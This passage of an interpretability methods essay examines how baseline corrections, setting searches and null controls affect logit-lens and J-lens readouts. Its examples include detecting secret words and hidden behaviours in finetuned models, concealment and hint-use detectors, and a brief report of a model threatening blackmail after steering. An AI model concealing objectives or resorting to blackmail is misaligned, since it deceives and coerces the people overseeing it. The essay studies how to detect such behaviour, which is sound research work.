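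In a test on film reviews, an offset could have hidden information rather than created an apparent success. Pythia 6.9B had to label each review "positive" or "negative". Both labels rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, but on average "positive" stayed ahead until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model deciding between the labels in the later layers. But a constant preference for "positive" could keep it ahead on negative reviews even if its lead were already smaller than on positive reviews. Comparing its lead on the two kinds of review would cancel the preference and show where the model first tells them apart.

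One experiment avoids the lens by taking the hidden state from a film-review prompt and putting it into the same layer while the model answers a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D after replacements in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after replacements in later ones. This supports a change partway through the network for tasks with fixed options, but doesn't test whether early layers guess frequent tokens.

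### Do multilingual models work through English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to ask whether models trained mostly on English process other languages through English. They studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower). At each layer, they compared the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent.

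In the 70-billion-parameter model, neither word had much probability in the first 40 of 80 layers. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar for German, French and Russian. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model's middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. They rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to show the final, non-English word early, which would have erased the effect they were looking for.

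A constant offset can't explain why the middle layers show "flower" for the flower prompt and a different English word for a prompt about something else. It could affect the lead of English over Chinese, which compares two tokens on the same input. If the average state at layer 60 favours English words in general, it raises each one's logit relative to that of its Chinese equivalent. As with frequent tokens, that general preference may itself be the finding. A reference made from similar translation prompts would remove it, along with the evidence that the model leans towards English.

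In his review, Nanda raises a different problem with Anthropic's multilingual J-lens results. He expects the English word and its equivalent in another language to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, with the English row perhaps slightly longer. The English word's logit would then vary more across inputs, and a top-k list favours tokens whose scores vary a lot. He still thinks, on balance, that the model represents things in English by default.

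Mean subtraction wouldn't answer this objection. For example, the rows for the Chinese and English words could point in the same direction, with lengths of 1 and 1.2. On the flower prompt, the state gives the Chinese word a logit of 10. On other inputs, that word's logit averages 0, with a standard deviation of 3.

| Score | English word | Chinese word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw logit | 12 | 10 |
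| Usual logit | 0 | 0 |
| Mean-subtracted | 12 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 3 |
| z-score | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Both words have the same usual score, so subtraction leaves the English lead at 2 points. Standardisation removes it, because the longer row increases the logit and its standard deviation by the same factor. But if the model often represents concepts through English words in its middle layers, this real bias could also make the logits of those words vary more. Dividing by the standard deviation would then remove some of the effect under study. Dividing by row length is a narrower test because it corrects only for length. For the J-lens, the relevant length is that of the token's J-lens vector.

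Nanda's objection applies in a slightly different form to Wendler and colleagues, who compared chosen pairs of words instead of counting languages in a top-k list, but row length could still affect their comparisons. In the largest Llama 2, the rows have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, about 15 per cent of the average. If the Chinese word had a logit of 20, an English row that pointed in the same direction but was 15 per cent longer would give a logit of 23, and 20 times the probability. The paper gives these lengths only for the whole vocabulary, not by language.

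Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested part of Nanda's premise in newer models while studying why models sometimes insert words from the wrong language. They sorted each vocabulary by script and counted how many tokens in each group had rows among the longest 5 per cent. If length had nothing to do with language, every figure would be about 5 per cent:

| Model | Chinese and Japanese (%) | Latin script (%) | Low-resource languages (%) |
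| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.74 | 4.61 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.52 | 5.50 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38 | 5.95 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 5.04 | 2.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |

Row length could help explain why a lens shows English instead of a low-resource language. It can't be a general explanation for why a lens shows English instead of Chinese, because Chinese and Japanese tokens are overrepresented among the longest rows in the Qwen models. The table also doesn't separate English from French or German, since all three are in the Latin group, and a token's chance of being in the longest 5 per cent is only a rough guide to average length.

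At one position where Qwen3 8B was about to switch language by mistake, dividing each logit by its row length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. The length correction can therefore change a top-k list, at least at the final layer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say that length explains only some of these errors, and that it can't explain confusion between English and Chinese because tokens in both languages have long rows.

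Other follow-up studies use raw scores. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reads only the top token at each layer. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. The threshold removes weak readings but not high defaults, and listing more synonyms for a language can raise its total. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) uses the top five tokens to compare three models, and finds that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Each model has its own defaults, so this comparison needs a separate reference for each. The paper describes its lens evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

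Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the English signal by changing hidden states and reading the model's translations. They paired a prompt that Gemma 3 4B translated well with a prompt for the same sentence that it translated badly, such as Hindi to English with Kashmiri to Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the last hidden state of the good prompt into the bad one. They repeated this with the state from a different sentence and with the average state over all the good prompts. In a fourth version, they added the average difference between good and bad prompts to the existing state.

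For 980 cases in which the good prompt translated into English, they measured how much closer the output came to the correct English translation. The gains are in points of chrF++, a score for overlap with a reference translation:

| What they put into the bad prompt | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State from the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| State from another sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
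| Average state | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Average difference, added | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, and so did an average state not specific to any sentence. The signal that switched the output to English was therefore the same for every sentence. Content began to matter at layer 17, where the gain was 36.1 with a state from the right sentence and 31.8 with one from another sentence. A reading-comprehension test showed the same timing. Copying in the state from the same question gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, while a state from another question gave 26 per cent, about chance.

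Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first carries a default English signal and then the content. The experiment in the table doesn't establish the default by itself. All the good prompts asked for English, so the shared vector may represent that request rather than a preference for English that is present for any target language. They also base the default on the logit lens and on pairs with other target languages, where the specific language was not settled until about layer 24. The three stages occurred in the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

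The part of a state that is the same across inputs can still affect what the model does. Subtracting the average over these prompts before reading layer 16 would remove the signal that switches the output to English. This correction is therefore appropriate for finding out what a sentence is about, but not which language the model is preparing to use.

None of these tests standardises each word's score at the middle layers, which would be the direct way to check Nanda's objection. Qwen models would suit such a test because their row lengths tend to favour Chinese, which would make an English lead harder to dismiss. Nanda's own replication comes closest to this test. His team used the Chinese word for each intermediate concept as a baseline for the English one in Qwen 3.6 27B, and the multilingual results held up both when they read the concepts and when they swapped them.

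## How can a correction be fitted to the answer being sought, and what checks catch it?

A researcher correcting a lens readout must choose reference inputs, a formula, a layer and other settings, and different choices give different lists. A researcher who expects to find "secretly" in a readout can keep changing the settings until it appears, and the final list doesn't show how many attempts it took. The researcher may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a setting that brings up the expected word looks like a setting that works.

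### How often a search succeeds by chance

These are some of the choices for a single prompt:

| Choice | Options a researcher might try | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference inputs | Corpus frequencies, neutral prompts, other positions in the document | 3 |
| Fraction of the baseline to subtract (α) | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 3 |
| Smoothing | None, or a small constant added to every probability | 2 |
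| Leading directions removed | 0, 1, 4, 8 | 4 |
| Layer | Five layers in the middle of the model | 5 |
| Position | Last token of the prompt, first token of the reply, average over the reply | 3 |
| Token filter | None, or whole words only | 2 |
| Target set | A few exact words, or related words as well | 2 |

Each option is defensible, and together they allow 4,320 combinations.

Suppose that the hidden state contains nothing relevant, and that each setting lists 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The researcher has a target set of 20 tokens and counts a list as a success if it contains any of them. The chance of a hit in one list is

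1 − (1 − 100/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.039

and the chance of at least one hit over 30 independent settings is

1 − (1 − 0.039)³⁰ ≈ 0.70

The result depends heavily on the size of the target set and the length of the list:

| Target tokens | Length of list | Chance of a hit in one list (%) | Chance over 30 independent settings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 11 |
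| 20 | 100 | 3.9 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 18 | 99.8 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real settings are correlated and real lists aren't random draws. Neighbouring layers or similar values of α usually give similar lists, and if all 30 settings gave the same list, the chance of a false hit would stay at 4 per cent. But if "fake" ranks in the top 100 on most inputs, a false hit is likely even with a single setting. A researcher therefore has to measure how often a search succeeds when there is nothing to find.

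The Bonferroni correction, a standard allowance for multiple tests, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent over 30 settings, each list would need a false-hit rate below 0.17 per cent, which here means reading only the top four tokens instead of the top 100. But the correction covers only the tests that the researcher counts. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, reports 43 sparse-autoencoder features that pass a Bonferroni correction. The signal replicated on independent releases of the data, but only in the assistant's replies, and it disappeared when whole conversations were pooled. There may be good reasons to use only the replies, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for that choice.

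### References that erase or inflate the target

The reference inputs can determine the result without any search. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model is hiding the word "gold", which has a raw logit of 5 on the suspect prompt. The researcher also applies the logit lens to an innocent passage about wedding rings, where "gold" has a raw logit of 4.

| Reference inputs | Usual logit of "gold" | Corrected, suspect prompt | Corrected, wedding rings |
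| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other replies from the same model | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary web text | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Texts chosen to avoid metals, money and colours | −2 | 7 | 6 |

If the model represents its secret in every reply, subtracting the other replies removes the evidence of it. Subtracting the texts without metals or money instead exaggerates the evidence. The resulting score of 7 looks strong, but the innocent passage scores 6 against the same reference. The gap between the two prompts is 1 point in every row, so a researcher who reports the gap can't enlarge it by changing the reference.

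*A topic detector not a lie detector*, a LessWrong post about a J-lens experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, describes a result that was inflated because the control prompts lacked the sensitive topic. The experiment measured how strongly words such as "Taiwan" were active when the model gave answers that followed political guidelines. Each of the 95 sensitive prompts had a control with the same structure. For example, the control for "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" asked about Iceland. On proper nouns, the signal separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97, which means a randomly chosen sensitive prompt had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

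The Iceland question differs from the Taiwan question in topic as well as in sensitivity. Prompts about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines showed 89 per cent of the signal. Against these benign prompts, the AUROC was 0.513 for "Taiwan", 0.581 for "Hong" and 0.446 for "Kong", which left almost no signal that could indicate concealment. The experiment was a pilot on one model with one random seed, but the control would have been necessary at any scale.

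Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, guard against subtracting a reference that contains the behaviour they are looking for. They train a small add-on to a finetuned model's weights that makes the model describe its own hidden behaviour. To find a direction for that behaviour, they average the hidden states on up to 500 of the finetuning examples and subtract the average on neutral prompts. If the finetuned model's states on the neutral prompts already carry the behaviour, they take the neutral average from the model before finetuning. This rule is sensible, but a researcher who applied it case by case could switch references whenever they disliked a result. Setting a numerical threshold for the switch in advance would prevent that.

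### Deciding what counts as a hit

A researcher can expand the target set after seeing the top tokens. For a model in *Diff Mining* whose secret word is "smile", the method's top tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". The paper describes words such as "photos" and "selfies" as associated with the secret. Someone who knows the answer can easily see the link, but someone who doesn't might well guess "camera". A fairer test would be to give the tokens to a judge who doesn't know the secret word.

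Cywiński and colleagues used such a judge in their work on secret knowledge. The model made one open-ended guess at each secret word, so guessing a related word counted as a failure.

In an earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) scored the tokens directly. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret noun without saying it, ran ten prompts on each, and read the replies with the logit lens at layer 32. For each reply, they averaged every token's probability over all positions, excluded tokens that appeared in the reply, and took the top one or five as guesses. They did much the same with sparse-autoencoder features. For comparison, they asked a second model to guess the word from the replies.

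| Method | Secret found in at least one of ten replies (%) | Most frequent guess correct (%) | Correct over all replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35.0 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Second model reading the hints, one guess | 95.0 | 80.0 | 54.5 |

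The success rate of the same lens readouts ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent, depending on the score. Cywiński and colleagues use the most lenient score as their main one, because an auditor can check a short list by hand, and they report the others alongside it.

The leniency alone doesn't explain the 75 per cent. Five guesses on each of ten replies allow up to 50 different words, and the researchers drew the secrets from a list of 1,000 common nouns. Fifty random nouns from that list would include the secret only 5 per cent of the time. Default tokens could do better than random ones, but they would have to include 15 of the 20 secrets to match the result. Counting how often each model's guesses include the other 19 secrets would test this directly, using the existing data.

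The rules of the game mean the model never says its secret, so the researchers could decide to filter out the words of the reply before seeing any list. This filter probably also acts as a rough baseline correction, since nearly every reply contains "the" and "a".

A researcher who filters tokens after seeing the list is fitting the correction to the answer. Suppose someone deletes punctuation, fragments and "uninformative" words until 20 tokens remain, which takes them down to rank 100. If they never delete a target, the chance of finding at least one of 20 target tokens on a random list rises from 0.8 per cent for a true top 20 to 3.9 per cent, because they have searched 100 tokens to report 20. If the researcher sets the rule before seeing the list, a program can apply it to comparison lists too, which then get the same advantage.

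Restricting the analysis to one class of tokens can matter just as much. In the Taiwan experiment, the AUROC was 0.97 for proper nouns alone but 0.55 for all classes pooled. The post reports both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the selection.

### Choosing settings on separate data

A researcher may try as many settings as needed, as long as the final test uses data that played no part in choosing them. Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there. In the model whose secret word was "smile", the word's probability peaked at around layers 30 to 37. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a layer this way. Choosing the layer on half of the 20 models and scoring only the other half would show how well the choice works on an unknown secret.

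*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's weights so that irrelevant details in maths problems mislead the model less. For each model, the researchers extracted directions from 20 pairs of problems, with one problem in each pair containing an irrelevant detail and the other omitting it. They used a separate calibration set to decide how many neurons and attention heads to edit, and excluded both sets of problems from the final evaluation.

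They also chose one setting for all models instead of the best one for each. The rule minimises regret, the accuracy that a model loses compared with its own best setting. With invented accuracies for two models, it works like this:

| Share of neurons edited | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Average regret (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70 | 60 | 2 |
| 25% | 69 | 63 | 1 |
| 50% | 64 | 64 | 3 |

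The rule picks 25 per cent, although that is not the best setting for either model. A lens user could choose α the same way on models with known secrets and then apply it unchanged to a new model.

Separate data protect against fitting the settings to particular examples, but if the examples are all alike, the settings may still fail on another kind of model or behaviour. Bhatt and Ivanova found that their answer corrections carried over to a different model in only 10 per cent of cases. Anthropic cites a similar problem with lie detectors, which failed to generalise from one type of lie to another on the Liars' Bench benchmark.

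### Running the same search where there is nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it involved many tests and did not account for their number.

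The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its hidden states and each sentence's sentiment. Without a correction for multiple tests, some combinations of layer and component passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, also predicted sentiment with non-trivial accuracy.

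Correcting for the number of tests is enough to remove such correlations. Results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network are harder to catch. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and calls passing this test "a low bar".

That test is especially easy to pass for a lens. A network with random weights has not learned to prefer common words, so a trained model could easily look different from it just because of its default tokens. The paper lists milder alternatives, such as resetting one block or using a partly trained checkpoint. A better test of a baseline correction keeps trained weights and removes only the content in question, by using unrelated prompts or the model from before finetuning.

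The null run must repeat the whole search. If the researcher tried 30 settings on the suspect prompt and kept the best list, they must also try 30 settings on each null prompt and keep the best list for each. If 35 of 100 null prompts yield a target token, the search has a false-positive rate of about 35 per cent.

Random target sets provide another null and leave the prompt unchanged. The idea resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes in 2019. They assigned each word a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels from hidden states. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. Accuracy on a real task is therefore evidence about the hidden states only so far as it exceeds accuracy on the random task.

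For a lens, a researcher can draw 99 random target sets of 20 tokens and run the whole search for each. If N is the number of random sets and k of them do at least as well as the real set, the probability of such a result by chance is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 39 such sets, p is 40/100, or 0.40, so the hit is weak evidence. Random sets drawn evenly from the vocabulary would contain many rare fragments, so their tokens should be chosen to be about as common as those in the real set. Each random set should also cover a single topic, such as sailing or tax, because related words tend to rise and fall together in the readout.

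If the real target set beats random ones, that shows the search favours it, but not why. In the Taiwan experiment, "Taiwan" would probably beat words about sailing just because the prompt mentions Taiwan.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* shows how to allow for a search across layers. A prompt counts as a success if the right concept ranks in the top ten at any layer in a middle band, so the method has many chances to succeed on each prompt. The researchers fixed the band before the evaluation. They built a random baseline by shuffling the rankings separately at each layer and applying the same any-layer rule. With J-lens clues, the method succeeded on 36.6 per cent of prompts, averaged over five models.

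However, shuffling also removes any default preference for particular concepts, so this baseline can't detect a concept that ranks high on every prompt. The benchmark consists of 1,200 pairs of related prompts, so a stricter comparison would be to look for each prompt's concept in the readout of the other prompt in its pair.

Kutsyk and Zieliński used two nulls for their self-reports. One of their eight models had no hidden behaviour, and in a separate test they replaced the behaviour direction with a random direction of matching geometry, which produced no report of the behaviour. A model without hidden behaviour is useful because a method can fluently report a behaviour that the model doesn't have, and an auditor who saw only one such report would have no reason to doubt it. Introspection Adapters, an older method that they tested, described a wrong behaviour more than 95 per cent of the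 time where it almost never reported the true one.

### Reporting every setting

Kutsyk and Zieliński also varied the two main numerical settings of their method and got similar results over a broad range. This is reassuring because a result that appears at only one value of α or one layer is more likely to come from searching over settings. Publishing results for the full range also lets readers correct for multiple attempts themselves.

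Agreement between settings can't rule out a fault they all share. For example, a lens that lists the same few common tokens for every prompt can score well at many layers without using the prompt. Counting how many different tokens rank first across prompts is a quick check for this.

### Comparing the lens with the text

A reader may be able to get everything in a lens readout from the prompt and the reply. The second model in Cywiński and colleagues' earlier study named 95 per cent of the secrets from the hints alone, against 75 per cent for the logit lens with five times as many guesses. The researchers don't expect guessing from hints to work on a model that actively conceals an objective. On these models, though, the lens result is evidence that the hidden states contain the secret, but not that an auditor needs a lens to find it.

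A pre-registered audit of the J-lens, posted in the comments under Anthropic's summary on LessWrong, gives a more detailed comparison. It tested Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions that the model could not reliably solve, such as counting problems, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The aim was to distinguish cases where the model followed the hint from cases where it resisted. Every prompt contained a hint, so detecting the hint would not help. The audit also excluded examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

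The lens score came from a word list applied to the readout at layer 20. The author chose the words, which included "mysterious" and "suspicious", using two ways of phrasing the hint. The final test used 282 examples with three other phrasings, and the author had published a fingerprint of the plan before running any evaluation. These were the results:

| Method | AUROC | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
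| J-lens word list | 0.746 | 0.685 to 0.802 |
| Word counts from the prompts | 0.690 | not given |
| J-lens word list, model's reasoning removed | 0.620 | 0.553 to 0.687 |
| Trained linear probe, model's reasoning removed | 0.612 | not given |
| J-lens word list on questions without hints | 0.591 | 0.532 to 0.659 |

The lens outperformed the word counts by 0.056, less than the margin the author had set in advance. The author concludes that the J-lens is not proven to be better than a word counter, which does not mean the two are equivalent. The lens's score of 0.746 would have looked like a clear success without the text baseline.

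The questions without hints were the null control. Each had the same label as its hinted twin, so a score that reflects only the use of hints should be 0.5. The result was 0.591, which was reported as chance, but its interval excludes 0.5. The lens therefore seems to pick up something about the questions themselves.

Question difficulty is a plausible confounder. *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* reports that, before a model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted whether a hint would change the model's answer, with an AUROC of 0.849. But according to the report, harder questions may both make a model more susceptible to hints and produce recognisable hidden states. It proposes testing this with hidden states from questions without hints, which is close to the null control in the J-lens audit.

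The lens beats the null by 0.155, less than the 0.246 by which it beats 0.5. The null also weakens the author's claim that the lens signal survives when the model's written reasoning is removed. The lens scored 0.620 in that test, only slightly above the null, and the two intervals overlap heavily. For comparison, the author removed random stretches of text instead, which gave 0.574 according to one comment and 0.59 according to another. A better test would compare the hinted and unhinted versions of each question as pairs, with the reasoning removed from both.

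Pre-registration also helped interpret the Taiwan experiment. The author had predicted that finetuning the model to assert the guideline-compliant view would lower the signal, since its output would no longer contradict what it "believes". The signal instead rose to 130 per cent of its original level on relevant tokens and 115 per cent on irrelevant ones. Without a prior prediction, it would have been easy to present the rise as evidence of a stronger belief. But pre-registration only fixes the plan in advance, so the control can still be poorly matched.

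### Changing the hidden state

The checks on token lists can't show whether the model uses what the lens finds. To test that, a researcher has to change the hidden state and measure the model's behaviour. The result doesn't depend on α or the reference, although the researcher may have used them to choose which direction to change.

An intervention's effect can also have a simpler explanation than the one proposed. When Anthropic switched off patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", its model threatened blackmail in some runs. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that this may work partly by stopping the model from writing those words, and that what it writes early in a reply affects what it does later. He still expects some effect beyond this, because the unmodified model never resorted to blackmail, even when it didn't mention that the test looked staged.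 Banning the same words from the output while leaving the hidden states alone would help separate the two explanations.

Nanda's own team gives an unusually detailed account of its choices in an experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean". The researchers subtracted the matching directions while the model replied to puns and similar prompts. The model normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the subtraction it praised the egg's nutritional value.

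The team tested two prompts of each type with 50 replies per prompt, and for each prompt and direction they used the largest strength that left the text coherent. They had picked the prompts because the Chinese tokens were prominent in them, not because the subtraction worked. They also report that they hand-picked the example replies, that changing any single position had no effect, and that removing the directions entirely was largely ineffective. The failed variants make the result look less certain, and the team calls it preliminary because subtracting a direction may just damage the model.

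SWEET's main results are changes in accuracy, which would be the same even if Fu and colleagues had misread a token list and given a direction the wrong name. They used the lists to help interpret their directions, then removed selected components' contributions along those directions and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. Across five models, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on problems with irrelevant details and 2 points on the original problems.

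A successful intervention doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that large networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour. Incompatible explanations can therefore pass causal tests, and removing a pathway the model uses may change nothing because another produces the same behaviour. So a corrected list that fails a causal test may still be right about what the hidden state contains.
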